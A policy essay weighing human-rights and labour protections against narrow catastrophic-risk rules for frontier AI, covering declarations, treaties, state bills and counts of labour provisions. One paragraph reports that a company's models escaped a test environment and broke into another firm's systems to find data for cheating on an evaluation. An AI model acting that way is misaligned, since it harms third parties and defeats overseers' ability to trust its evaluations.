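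The declaration is more specific about laboratory staff than the summit texts were. Governments committed to offering "secure and confidential channels" through which employees and "other relevant stakeholders" can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This promise, like the similar clause in the EU's Code, might cover a contractor's data labeller, but only when they report a systemic risk. The developers' commitment is weaker, since they only recognised the importance of reporting lines that protect internal researchers. EU signatories already have the whistleblower directive, so the governments' promise could change more in a country without such a law.

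Governments also recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, both "to protect the interests of those affected" and to give AI companies legal certainty. Clear cross-border rules would help people like the Kenyan moderators, whose lawsuit against Meta led to a dispute over whether a Kenyan court could hear it. The restriction to large-scale damage would exclude most individual claims, though a fault in one model that kept thousands of people from getting a job interview might qualify.

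The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds four civil society signatories: LawZero (the AI safety laboratory that Yoshua Bengio founded), SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri (a French foreign policy institute). All four work on AI safety or international policy, and none represents workers. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that even the French safety group CeSIA thought the text lacked enforcement power. The whistleblower promise has the same weakness, because an engineer cannot enforce it until a signatory state turns it into law.

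Britain wants to go further during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, proposes a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should inform governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine while staying out of the hands of bad actors. The guardrails do not mention workers or rights. The document mentions employment only as a benefit, where Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes that AI will help to "create good jobs".

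Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before the announcement, planned to speak to OpenAI's, and took advice from the government's AI Security Institute. The announcement mentions no meeting with a union or a rights group. Burnham argued that "elected governments serving the public" should shape AI's future, and on that view workers are already represented as voters. The Compact has no agreed text yet, so its contents could still change. The G20 has a long-established consultation group for unions, Labour 20, which Britain could use.

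The same announcement shows how a security agenda can help individuals without giving them rights. It reports a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools, and the government responded with a review of every department's cyber defences. Benefit claimants need a secure payment system, but they may also need a way to challenge a wrong decision by the department's own software, which the proposal does not address.

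### The United Nations

The Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024, covers rights in more detail than the summit declarations. It calls on technology companies to carry out human rights due diligence and to give people access to an effective remedy. These are the two main demands of those who want frontier rules built on human rights. The Compact also commits governments to support retraining for people affected by automation. But it is not binding, and it covers digital technology as a whole. Governments negotiated the text, and companies and civil society groups could contribute to the consultations.

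The Compact led the General Assembly to set up two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individual experts and write reports meant to inform policy without prescribing it. A labour economist can sit on the panel, but unions and employers have no reserved seats. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and other interested groups, with the first two set for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Its agenda includes human rights and the social and economic effects of AI. Unions can put their case there, but the meeting ends with a non-binding summary by its co-chairs.

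Other UN-linked forums have given labour more attention. The IGF Policy Network on AI made dialogue on labour issues one of its four subjects in 2024, alongside liability, the environment and the compatibility of different countries' rules. The ILO, a UN agency, gives workers a formal part in decisions. Each member country sends two government delegates, one employer and one worker to its annual conference, and all four can vote on new labour conventions. *AI for fair work* (2022), which borrowed something from this method, contains ten principles for AI in the workplace developed in consultation with all three groups. The principles are voluntary, but they show that rules on AI can be drafted with workers' representatives, which the governments behind the frontier statements did not try.

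### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. A state that joins must ensure that public bodies' use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from a system's design to its retirement. The Convention sets out seven principles, including equality, privacy, transparency and accountability. States must also ensure that risks to rights are assessed, and consider banning uses that are incompatible with those rights.

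Its provisions on remedies would be the most useful to an individual. Where an AI system can significantly affect someone's human rights, the state must ensure that the person can complain to a competent authority and has enough information to contest a decision that the system made or substantially influenced.

The Convention lets each government decide how to deal with private companies. Suppose two hospitals, one public and one private, use the same software to decide which nurses' contracts to renew. The public hospital comes under the Convention's core duties. For the private one, the government can either apply the Convention's principles and obligations to private companies or deal with the risks they create through "other appropriate measures". Negotiators settled on this wording after the United States had opposed compulsory coverage of the private sector. Almost all frontier developers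 are private companies, so what the Convention would require of them depends on the same choice. The European Commission intends to implement the Convention through the AI Act, so people in the EU would have much the same claims as they already have under the Act.

The Convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much data labelling takes place before a model's release, so a government could argue that the Convention does not cover the labellers.

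The preamble to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence cites the European Social Charter, a treaty that protects the right to organise and to bargain collectively. The convention's binding articles contain no clause on employment. States are to seek public discussion and consultation on important questions about AI "as appropriate", so each government decides whether unions take part.

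The 46 members negotiated the Convention with the EU and other countries, including Japan and the United States, while companies, academics and civil society groups attended as observers. From early 2023, governments did the detailed drafting in a group closed to those observers. CAIDP has since campaigned for countries to ratify the Convention and commit to applying it fully to private companies.

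The signatories include Canada, the EU, Japan, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not Kenya. A state must ratify a treaty, not just sign it, to be bound by its duties. The Convention enters into force roughly three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. It had not entered into force by mid-2026, so a nurse at either hospital would still have to rely on other law.

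### Four counts of labour in AI rules

Four recent counts address whether labour is rare in AI rules generally or only in the best-known ones, a question that reading texts one at a time leaves open. Digital Policy Alert produced the largest count of legal duties in November 2026. It is an independent repository of policy changes affecting the digital economy and links its entries to official government sources (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, 2026). An October 2026 ILO working paper by Jordi Agustí-Panareda and Daniel Samaan cites a review of ethics guidelines, according to Human Resources Director's *AI ethics guidelines overlook labour standards, ILO paper finds* (2026). The World Benchmarking Alliance, in *Closing the workforce blind spot in corporate AI governance* (2026), examined what large technology companies publish. One researcher posted the fourth count,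 a scoring exercise, on an online forum in 2026.

| Count | Texts | Method | Result for labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Policy Alert | 84 AI laws and regulations | Coded 935 separate requirements by the concern they address | Labour was among the two least regulated concerns |
| Review cited by the ILO paper | 245 AI ethics guidelines from many kinds of organisation | Analysed the wording with language-processing software and large language models | Over 60% discuss work; under 20% mention the ILO or its standards |
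| World Benchmarking Alliance | AI-related public documents of 200 technology companies | Sorted references into job loss, retraining and general mentions of the workforce | 26 companies mention the workforce, 13 mention retraining and one mentions possible job loss |
| Forum exercise | 21 laws, declarations and company policies relevant to frontier AI | Scored coverage of 29 risks from 0 (absent) to 3 (enforceable) | Economic risks averaged 0.30; alignment and control averaged 1.04 |

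The ILO figures suggest that most guideline writers thought about work but did not consult existing international labour law. At least two thirds of the guidelines that discuss work do not mention the ILO, even if every guideline that mentions it also discusses work. But searching for the ILO by name is a narrow test, because a guideline could support the right to join a union without naming the organisation that wrote the convention on it. ILO staff also wrote the paper, and they may be more inclined than others to see the ILO's absence as a serious gap.

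Agustí-Panareda and Samaan compared five common principles of AI ethics (justice, doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and explicability) with the foundations of the ILO's standards. They found considerable agreement on the first three, but no clear equivalent of collective bargaining in AI ethics, which deals largely with individuals. A company could therefore follow typical guidelines closely, with explanations and fairness tests for each employee, and still refuse to negotiate with a union over its AI software.

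The World Benchmarking Alliance found that companies often present employees as users of AI tools or as beneficiaries of higher productivity. The 13% of companies that mention the workforce include these cases, so a much smaller share acknowledges any harm to workers. Deutsche Telekom was the only company of the 200 to acknowledge that AI may displace jobs, even though the number of companies with published AI principles rose from 52 in 2023 to 77 in 2025. Companies also rarely disclosed the part that workers such as Kenya's content moderators play in training AI systems.

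The companies did better on a broader measure, with about 24% disclosing programmes to soften the effects of technological change on their workforce. More than half of these were telecommunications companies. A company can plan for job losses without attributing them to AI, and a search of its AI documents will miss those plans. The sample consists of influential technology companies, many of which do not build frontier models, so it cannot show how frontier developers as a group, or the employers who use their models, behave.

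### Why the counts can mislead

These collections of AI laws omit much of the law that protects workers, because it is not about AI. For example, a German works council can block monitoring software under a 1972 statute on workplace representation. A country with strong unions and good employment law might therefore look worse than one that had passed a weak AI act with a paragraph on jobs. Digital Policy Alert's result is good evidence that lawmakers seldom put labour duties into AI legislation, but poor evidence of how much protection workers have.

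Counting mentions of labour can also overstate protection. The Delhi declaration would count as a text that deals with work, although its passages on retraining do not entitle anyone to it. President Biden's executive order would have scored very highly, but it has since been revoked. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, records a similar concern about AI principles in general. Nearly all countries and organisations now endorse some, but participants in the agency's discussions noted that these remain aspirations without practical tools and mechanisms.

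Digital Policy Alert partly avoids this problem by counting requirements instead of words, but its count still gives a ban the same weight as a duty to keep records. The count also does not show whom a duty benefits or who can enforce it. For example, a duty to test hiring software for bias might appear under discrimination and not under labour, even though it protects job applicants.

The forum exercise scored a text 1 for acknowledging a risk, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions backed by audits, penalties or an oversight body. When the researcher grouped the 29 risks into eight categories and compared them across the 21 texts, 58% of the results were 0 and only 2% were 3. This scoring distinguishes a mention from an entitlement better than a keyword search does. However, an oversight body can enforce a duty without the injured person having any claim, as happens under the EU's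 rules for general-purpose models.

The averages also don't show whether a company can change the rules that apply to it. Anthropic's safety policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control, against 1.3 for the EU AI Act, although Anthropic can rewrite the policy but not the Act. The 0.30 for economic risks covers financial stability and market concentration as well as jobs, so it doesn't measure attention to labour alone. One researcher chose the texts, divided up the risks and assigned the scores. The researcher published the supporting excerpts so others can check the work, but dividing the risks differently could change the averages considerably.

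Despite these faults, all four counts indicate that texts written specifically about AI rarely mention labour. The counts cover laws, ethics guidelines, company documents and frontier policies, so a single quirk of method is unlikely to explain the result. Whether this leaves workers unprotected depends on the laws that the counts left out.

In response to this scarcity, the World Benchmarking Alliance wants existing workforce reporting standards to require companies to disclose significant changes caused by AI. Companies would report how many roles are at stake, by function, and how much they are spending on retraining. The model is climate reporting, where European standards already expect companies to disclose how the move to cleaner production affects their staff. The Alliance also proposes that employers notify labour authorities before large deployments that are likely to affect jobs.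 Advance notice could give a union time to negotiate before redundancy notices go out, provided that the authorities share the information and the employer has a duty to bargain.

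## The case for limiting frontier rules to catastrophic risk

Someone can want frontier rules to cover only catastrophes and still care about jobs and discrimination. Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, told Tech Brew that the Act was "just one of many bills" and that colleagues had others on the workforce (*New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill*, 2025). He chose catastrophic risk because he thought other laws were not really addressing it.

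SB 53 was written to put the advice of Governor Newsom's expert group into law. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Developers would publish information about their models and safety practices, outside evaluators would check their claims, and a reporting system would collect accounts of accidents. The report did not endorse any particular bill.

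The California Report also leaves out AI's effects on labour, because it treats the governor's request as mainly about governing frontier models. Some of the 60 or so responses to the draft asked for more on the future of work and on training, and the report lists these subjects as outside its scope. The report is not evidence that frontier laws should leave workers out, because it did not examine that question.

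### Only developers can control some dangers

Only frontier developers can put certain safeguards in place, while employers control how they treat their staff. Supporters of narrow rules conclude that frontier laws should cover the dangers only a developer can control and leave the workplace to laws for employers.

The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) defended the first part of this argument in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Because so few companies work at the frontier, a government can oversee them without a large increase in its capacity. Ball listed safeguards for which only the developer could take primary responsibility, including checking training data for security flaws, making a model resist attempts to bypass its safety limits, and giving government testers access before release. A hospital or restaurant chain that buys access to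 a finished model can do little of this.

One item on Ball's list concerns work. He wanted developers to tell the government and the public how people use their models, so that economists can study the labour market. Only the developer can see how much translation or bookkeeping its model does across thousands of customers. Under Ball's own test, therefore, frontier rules can include at least one duty about work.

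Critics reply that a developer's design choices determine what employers can control later. Ball argued similarly that if AI agents committed 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each one, while the developer would have little obligation to prevent them. He thought acting on the developer would be more efficient. The same reasoning applies to a biased model used in hundreds of recruitment products. Bommasani and colleagues drew a related lesson from the early internet, where initial technical decisions persisted even after their risks became clear.

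This reply holds for faults inside the model and for information that only the developer has, but not for most decisions about staff. For example, Burger King decides how to use a count of how often an employee says "please", and a less biased OpenAI model would not change that. Employers should carry most workplace duties, but that doesn't justify exempting developers from testing for bias.

### Narrow duties are easier to enforce

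A regulator can enforce a duty only if it can tell when a company has broken it. Supporters of narrow rules argue that this is possible for a short list of severe harms but not for a duty to consider every fundamental right, which companies would respond to with paperwork. Ball cited the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment and a Colorado law on AI and consumer protection as rules that add procedures to companies' existing legal obligations. He wanted regulators to develop quantitative, objective standards instead.

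The California Report also favours starting small with incident reporting. Some reporting systems in other fields have collected so many minor events that officials struggled to find the important ones. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommended covering a tightly defined set of harms at first and regularly reviewing whether to add more. They also warned against letting companies decide whether a rule applies to them, because widespread "null compliance" had undermined an earlier AI policy in New York. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar weakness, since each developer judges whether biased hiring counts as a systemic risk.

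American constitutional law gives legislators another reason to be precise. Courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure requirement if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A test result fits that description better than a company's opinion on whether its model respects human dignity.

A duty limited to catastrophic risk may still be hard to measure, and a developer can fill in a safety framework as mechanically as a rights assessment. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risks but sets no particular standard for their answers. Narayanan and colleagues compared five governance proposals, including OpenAI's policy and SB 1047, and found no consensus on which techniques best reduce harm.

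Some harms to rights are easier to measure than catastrophic risks. For example, a developer can test for age bias by giving its model pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age and comparing the ratings. In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues described the evidence of harm from bias and privacy violations as clear and established, and the evidence on biological attacks, hacking, loss of control and large-scale job effects as unclear but growing. The evidence on hacking is much stronger now, but bias is still as easy to test as it was then.

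Legislators could also choose which models to regulate based on how people use them. Bommasani and colleagues suggested counting a model's commercial users and considering whether they use it in areas such as employment, housing and health. Developers who release their models openly may not know who uses them, so a regulator would need data from other companies, such as those that host the models.

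A few precise duties are easier to enforce than an open-ended list of rights, which is a good reason to prefer them. But this does not justify limiting the rules to catastrophic risk, because one of those duties could be to test for discrimination in hiring.

### Ball's private regulators

Ball's own proposal covers a narrow set of harms and moves most of the oversight to private bodies. A legislature would set up a commission to license private regulators, which would set safety and security standards and conduct yearly audits of developers that chose to join. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (civil claims for injury or loss) over harm that other people cause by misusing their models. A developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

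Developers might all choose the most lenient regulator, so Ball added a penalty. If the commission revoked a negligent regulator's licence, every developer that the regulator had certified would lose its protection. This would give careful companies a reason to avoid lax regulators.

Ball's scheme focuses on physical injury and on lost or damaged property. Legislators could add algorithmic bias, but Ball would then give developers matching protection from civil rights claims. A rejected applicant might be better off if the scheme left bias out, because she would keep any civil rights claim she has against the developer.

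Other people would lose some legal protection under the narrow version. A pensioner who lost his savings to a fraudster using a certified model could not normally sue the developer for failing to take reasonable care. People in his position would have to rely on the private regulator's standards to prevent such fraud. On the three-level test, Ball's plan takes an entitlement away from some individuals in exchange for better prevention, and it gives them no say in the standards.

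### Job loss and public money

People who lose their jobs need income and help finding new work, whether the cause was a model, a merger or a recession. Most job losses are also hard to trace to one model. A frontier rule could save those jobs only by making models less useful or by keeping people on tasks that a machine can do. Taxes, training and insurance can help every displaced worker without holding back the technology, so on this view they are the better response.

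Ball argued that a technical regulator should not settle conflicts over people's livelihoods. AI threatens the economic interests of lawyers, educators, health care companies and the media, among others. If one agency controlled frontier AI, each group could press it for rules that protected the group's income. His example was a rule requiring licensed professionals to review AI output that competes with their profession's work. He accepted that these groups have a legitimate right to lobby, but he thought elected legislatures should weigh their interests against those of consumers, who might gain from cheaper services.

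This is a convincing argument against blocking a model over job losses. A regulator would have to predict how many clerks thousands of employers would dismiss and decide how many dismissals were too many.

This argument is much less convincing as a reason for frontier laws to ignore work. Legislators who want to fund retraining need to know which jobs are changing, and developers disclose little about this. In a 2024 index that Bommasani and colleagues cited, developers scored an average of 15% for transparency about their models' effects after release, the lowest score of any area. Requiring developers to publish data on how people use models at work would help legislators direct the retraining money.

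Public money also does nothing about constant monitoring or an unfair rejection, because the people affected may never lose a job. It would also miss some who do lose work. Freelance writers were among the first to lose income after ChatGPT's release, and ordinary unemployment insurance in the United States generally excludes the self-employed. SB 53 and the RAISE Act raise no money for displaced workers, so a legislature that passes only a narrow frontier law has carried out only half of the plan.

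### Do narrow bills pass more easily?

Each new subject in a bill can bring new opponents who delay or block it, leaving people unprotected. Supporters of narrow rules therefore prefer to pass a law on catastrophic risk now and deal with employment separately. Bores compared a comprehensive AI law to having "one economy bill". He told Tech Brew that bundling everything could mean failing on many issues, whereas separate bills on chatbots, deepfakes and education could advance at the same time.

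California's experience seems to support this, since SB 1047 failed and the lighter SB 53 became law. Anthropic and Meta both welcomed the new law, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

The comparison is misleading, though, because SB 1047 was also about catastrophic risk. SB 53 differed mainly in how much it required of developers. Amendments listed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also took contractors out of the whistleblower clause. California's experience shows that bills with lighter duties pass more easily, but not that a clause on workers would have defeated the bill. SB 53 passed with three seats for labour on its computing consortium, and one of its sponsors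 was an economic advocacy group, Economic Security California Action (2025).

The plan also depends on the separate bills becoming law. California's SB 7, on employers' automated decisions, dealt with one subject, as Bores would advise, but Newsom vetoed it. Broad laws sometimes pass, as the EU's AI Act did, although the EU has since postponed many of the duties that would help job applicants.

Even bills centred on frontier developers have met opposition in Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft in June 2026 that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Labour unions and consumer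 advocates opposed it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

A Senate draft that September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, give the government power to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). For workers, such a law could be worse than no federal frontier law if it cancelled state protections they use.

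Another explanation for the narrow scope of the laws that pass, according to critics, is that companies do not write rules about harms they profit from. Companies did take part in the drafting. Bores sent his first version to all the major developers in August 2024 and received proposed edits on three successive versions. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. Those practices dealt with dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, not job loss.

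The California Report gives some support to this explanation. Bommasani and colleagues found that incident reporting works well for risks that both regulators and industry want to address. No developer wants a terrorist to use its model to build a biological weapon, but a developer may earn more when an employer uses its model to replace clerks.

Profit does not fully explain why the laws concentrate on catastrophes, since SB 1047 already had that focus and much of the industry opposed it. Industry pressure better explains why the laws' duties are weak, given the cuts to audits and penalties. Because of that pressure, legislators who want developers to disclose effects on jobs will probably have to require disclosure and have outsiders check the figures.

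### The growth and competition argument

Some opponents of broad AI rules also oppose narrow ones. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, opposed the RAISE Act in 2025, although the Act applied only to large developers and catastrophic harms. The coalition said it supported rules for "genuinely high-risk" uses of AI but that the Act and similar bills threatened New York's position as a centre of innovation, according to City & State New York (2025). *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (R Street Institute, 2025), a joint letter from several associations, predicted "unworkable burdens on technology developers". A $100 million political fund backed by investors and AI companies later made Bores's campaign for Congress its first target.

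The Act's sponsors want narrow rules for safety reasons. The Office of Senator Andrew Gounardes (2025) compared the required safety plan to seatbelts and airbags. When Congress considered stopping states from regulating AI for ten years, Gounardes and Bores objected in *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible* (Office of Senator Andrew Gounardes) that AI systems can "discriminate, manipulate, and cause real harm". They defended the states' power to protect civil rights, although their own bill did not use that power.

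President Trump's position in late 2026 is closer to that of the Act's opponents. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed anything that would "control and stifle" it. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quoted him as opposing "robust regulation", but Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quoted the phrase as "globalist regulation", which would leave more room for American laws.

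Hürriyet Daily News linked Trump's view to his fear that international rules could hold the United States back in its race with China. But his administration does regulate AI when it expects the rules to slow China. Days before the speech, it moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips.

Ball wants some safety rules but shares the concern about China. He argued that "every month matters" in AI development and that one bad court ruling could set the American industry back by much more than a month. Bommasani and colleagues, by contrast, saw a risk that failures of quality or safety could damage the reputation of American AI abroad.

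Competition with China is a reason to avoid rules that delay the training or release of models. It is a much weaker reason to oppose a rule that makes employers explain dismissals, because those explanations take no chips or researchers away from a laboratory. Such a rule could still slow the adoption of AI and reduce developers' sales, but legislators can weigh that cost to business against the harm to the person dismissed, as they do with other employment laws.

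## The human rights case and what it would require

Supporters of a human rights approach would not let lawmakers settle every question by weighing costs against benefits. They accept that a government may sometimes limit a person's right, but not merely because other people gain more than that person loses. If a hiring model saves employers $30 million and costs disabled applicants $12 million, those applicants still have a right to equal treatment.

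A regulator who takes this view therefore starts with the people a model may harm and what they are owed, rather than the total harm it could do.

### From a model's risks to people's claims

In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) object to treating risk as an objective property of a model. People choose which risks to name and measure, and companies draw up their lists of risks partly to suit their own operations. Once a company describes a danger as a technical problem, its engineers look for a technical safeguard, and accountability and remedy get less attention.

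One of their examples is OpenAI's disclosure in summer 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to find data that would help them cheat on an evaluation. News reports described a "rogue" agent. An independent investigation excluded governance from its scope but still listed several human design decisions that had contributed to the incident. OpenAI also acknowledged that an internal team had noticed in May that an agent from the experiment was using the internet. Engineers studying the risk would ask how to contain the next model. A rights assessment would also cover who approved the test, what OpenAI owed to Hugging Face's users, and whether any of them needed a warning or compensation.

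The example supports Domino and Weedon's argument about accountability, but it does not show that capabilities are a matter of perspective. Testers can measure whether a model can break into a poorly defended server. But the company chooses what to test for and what to do about the results.

Access Now's *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* is harsher about the AI safety movement. It accuses even moderate safety groups of a "radically utilitarian" approach, which judges policies by total welfare, and of distracting the public with science fiction risks that will never materialise. The break-in at Hugging Face has undermined that prediction, but the objection to adding up harms does not depend on it. Human rights law protects life, so a rights-based framework would also have to cover a model that could help someone kill thousands of people.

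Governments have begun to endorse this approach in general terms. On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution solely on AI's effects on human rights, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*. Thirteen states sponsored it, and nobody asked for a vote. Its preamble refers to decent labour standards, human rights due diligence, impact assessments and effective remedies. Four days earlier, 80 organisations and experts had endorsed MAP-AI's open letter, *Centering human rights in AI governance*. However, Council resolutions do not bind states, and developers cannot comply with a call for remedies until someone specifies what they must do.

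### Whose rights, and which harms come first

The fullest account of what companies owe people is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect rights, and both must help provide remedies. The Principles are not binding, but many of the largest AI companies have committed to them, according to Access Now. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) traces the AI Act's rights assessments to the Principles' idea of due diligence. No frontier AI law in Europe or the United States follows the Principles in full, but they give a good idea of what a law that did so would contain.

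A developer would begin by listing the people its model affects and the rights at stake for each group. For a model sold to recruiters, the list would include job applicants, recruiters whose work the software monitors, and the labellers who prepared the training data. The developer would also need to know how people use the model in different countries. For *Building LLMs?*, Popken and Raman (2026) interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about language models in law, education and journalism. Those in the Global South tended to use the models for more ambitious tasks, sometimes as substitutes for scarce lawyers or teachers.

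These uses can both help and harm people's rights. A model's legal advice can give a tenant better access to justice, but she may lose her home if the advice is false. Popken and Raman want developers to test models on tasks linked to specific human rights risks. A developer would learn more about the tenant's position from a test on eviction cases than from a general accuracy score.

Next, the developer would work out how it is connected to each harm. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that causes a harm must stop it and provide a remedy. A company that contributes to a harm must stop contributing, help with the remedy, and use its influence to reduce whatever harm remains. If the only connection is through a supplier or customer, the company should press that business to change and consider ending the relationship.

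Before a company ends a contract with a supplier, it should consider how that would affect people's rights. When Meta ended its contract with Sama, for example, it should have considered the Nairobi workers who would lose their jobs, whatever its reason for leaving.

No company can deal with every harm at once, so the Principles put the most severe first. Severity depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and how far it can be undone. Suppose a developer learns that 40 labellers have lasting trauma from violent footage, and that a fault in its model has sent 100,000 customers the wrong invoice. The trauma comes first, even though the invoices affect far more people, because it is graver and staff can correct the invoices within a week.

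A model that could help someone release a deadly virus would rank near the top on all three measures, so this method does not neglect catastrophic risk. Unlike a catastrophe threshold, it also requires the company to address harms further down the list, first those involving the labellers and then those involving the invoices. A law like California's SB 53 does not require the company to address either.

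### When a company or government may limit a right

Most rights allow some limits, and courts in Europe and elsewhere judge these limits with a proportionality test. Suppose a government department wants a frontier model to read all its employees' messages to find out who is leaking benefit claimants' records.

The department must first show that a published law allows the monitoring, in terms clear enough for staff to know when it can happen. It also needs a legitimate aim, and protecting claimants' records is one. Necessity is harder to show, because it requires that no less intrusive method would work about as well. A log of who opened each record might identify the leaker without anyone reading a message. Even if the logs don't help, a court would ask whether catching the leaker justifies reading the messages of hundreds of people who have leaked nothing.

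Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) point out in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* that Article 52(1) of the EU Charter also requires any limit on a right to respect the essence of that right. The department could not leave its staff with no private communication at all, however useful the scan.

A few rights allow no limits. For example, a developer cannot justify forced labour at a labelling contractor by pointing to the value of the finished model. The proportionality test developed as a check on governments, and it usually applies to private companies through statutes such as those on data protection and discrimination. A rights-based frontier law would therefore have to state which limits on rights developers and employers must justify, and to whom.

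### Consultation, explanation and remedy

The Guiding Principles call for meaningful consultation with the people a company may harm, who often have information the company lacks. In the example of the leaked records, staff might explain that the access logs are useless because twelve people share one password. This could change the conclusion about necessity, or show that the department should start by issuing separate passwords. The department would still make the decision after hearing from staff, so this kind of consultation does not give them a full part in it.

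A person affected by a decision first needs to know that a model was involved, since otherwise she has no reason to ask. She also needs an explanation specific enough to contest, such as "The system treated your two-year employment gap as a lack of experience," rather than a general account of how neural networks learn. Someone with the time and authority to overturn the decision should then review it.

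If the decision was wrong, the remedy should bring her as close as possible to where she would have been without the mistake. That might mean a new interview, or compensation if someone else already has the job. The employer should also correct the fault so that it does not reject other applicants for the same reason. It often cannot do this alone, because it cannot inspect or retrain the model. A frontier AI law could require the developer to supply test results for different groups, help investigate complaints and correct faults that start in the model.

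### Who would supervise

A regulator outside the company needs the power to demand records, order changes and hear complaints from individuals. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights recommends a single AI regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, the Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse doubts that any major power can currently supervise AI in the interests of human rights. He sets three conditions for doing so. A government must be able to enforce rules on the main developers and deployers. It needs technological power, meaning a good share of frontier development and computing infrastructure within its jurisdiction. It also needs a commitment to rights that holds even when it conflicts with the interests of the state and the market.

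China has reach and technology but subordinates rights to party control. The United States has the technology but governs it weakly. The European Union has the strongest commitment to rights but builds few frontier models. Risse calls this a trilemma because no bloc meets more than two of the conditions, and other countries have to position themselves among the three blocs. He regards it as a political problem that reform could solve, since the conditions are logically compatible.

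Technological power is the most doubtful of the three. The EU's AI Office can already fine a foreign developer, and few companies want to lose access to the European market. Risse acknowledges this influence but considers it weakest over training and design, which outsiders cannot easily observe. He is probably right about developers, but the problem is much smaller with employers, because a labour inspector can visit a European warehouse even if the developer of its software is based elsewhere. A framework that also placed duties on employers would therefore depend less on where companies build frontier models.

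Europe's commitment to rights also has gaps. Access Now complained that the AI Act and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention contain so many exemptions that they make a mockery of the rights they claim to promote. Its examples include the AI Act's transparency exemptions for police and migration authorities. These may leave a migrant less able than a job applicant to find out how a system treated her, even though she may have more at stake.

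### Rights at work in UN and EU law

The EU Charter and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, already list many rights for workers, so a rights-based framework would not need to invent new ones.

| Subject | UN covenant | EU Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Access to work | Chance to earn a living by freely chosen work, with state training programmes (Article 6) | Freedom to choose an occupation (15); free job placement services (29) |
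| Conditions | Fair wages, equal pay for equal work, safety, rest and equal opportunity for promotion (7) | Safe and dignified conditions, limits on hours and paid leave (31) |
| Unions | Right to form and join unions, and to strike within national law (8) | Right to join unions (12); collective bargaining and strikes (28) |
| Information | No separate article | Information and consultation in good time (27) |
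| Dismissal | No separate article, but the UN committee reads Article 6 as covering unfair dismissal | Protection against unjustified dismissal (30) |
| Young people | Protection from economic exploitation (10) | Ban on child labour and protection for young workers (32) |
| Income without work | Social security (9) | Social security, including after loss of employment (34) |

The AI Act's introductory text lists "workers' rights" among the rights that high-risk systems can harm, and Lewis and colleagues match the phrase to Articles 15 and 27 to 32 of the Charter. Other Charter rights matter at work, such as data protection, non-discrimination and the right to an effective remedy.

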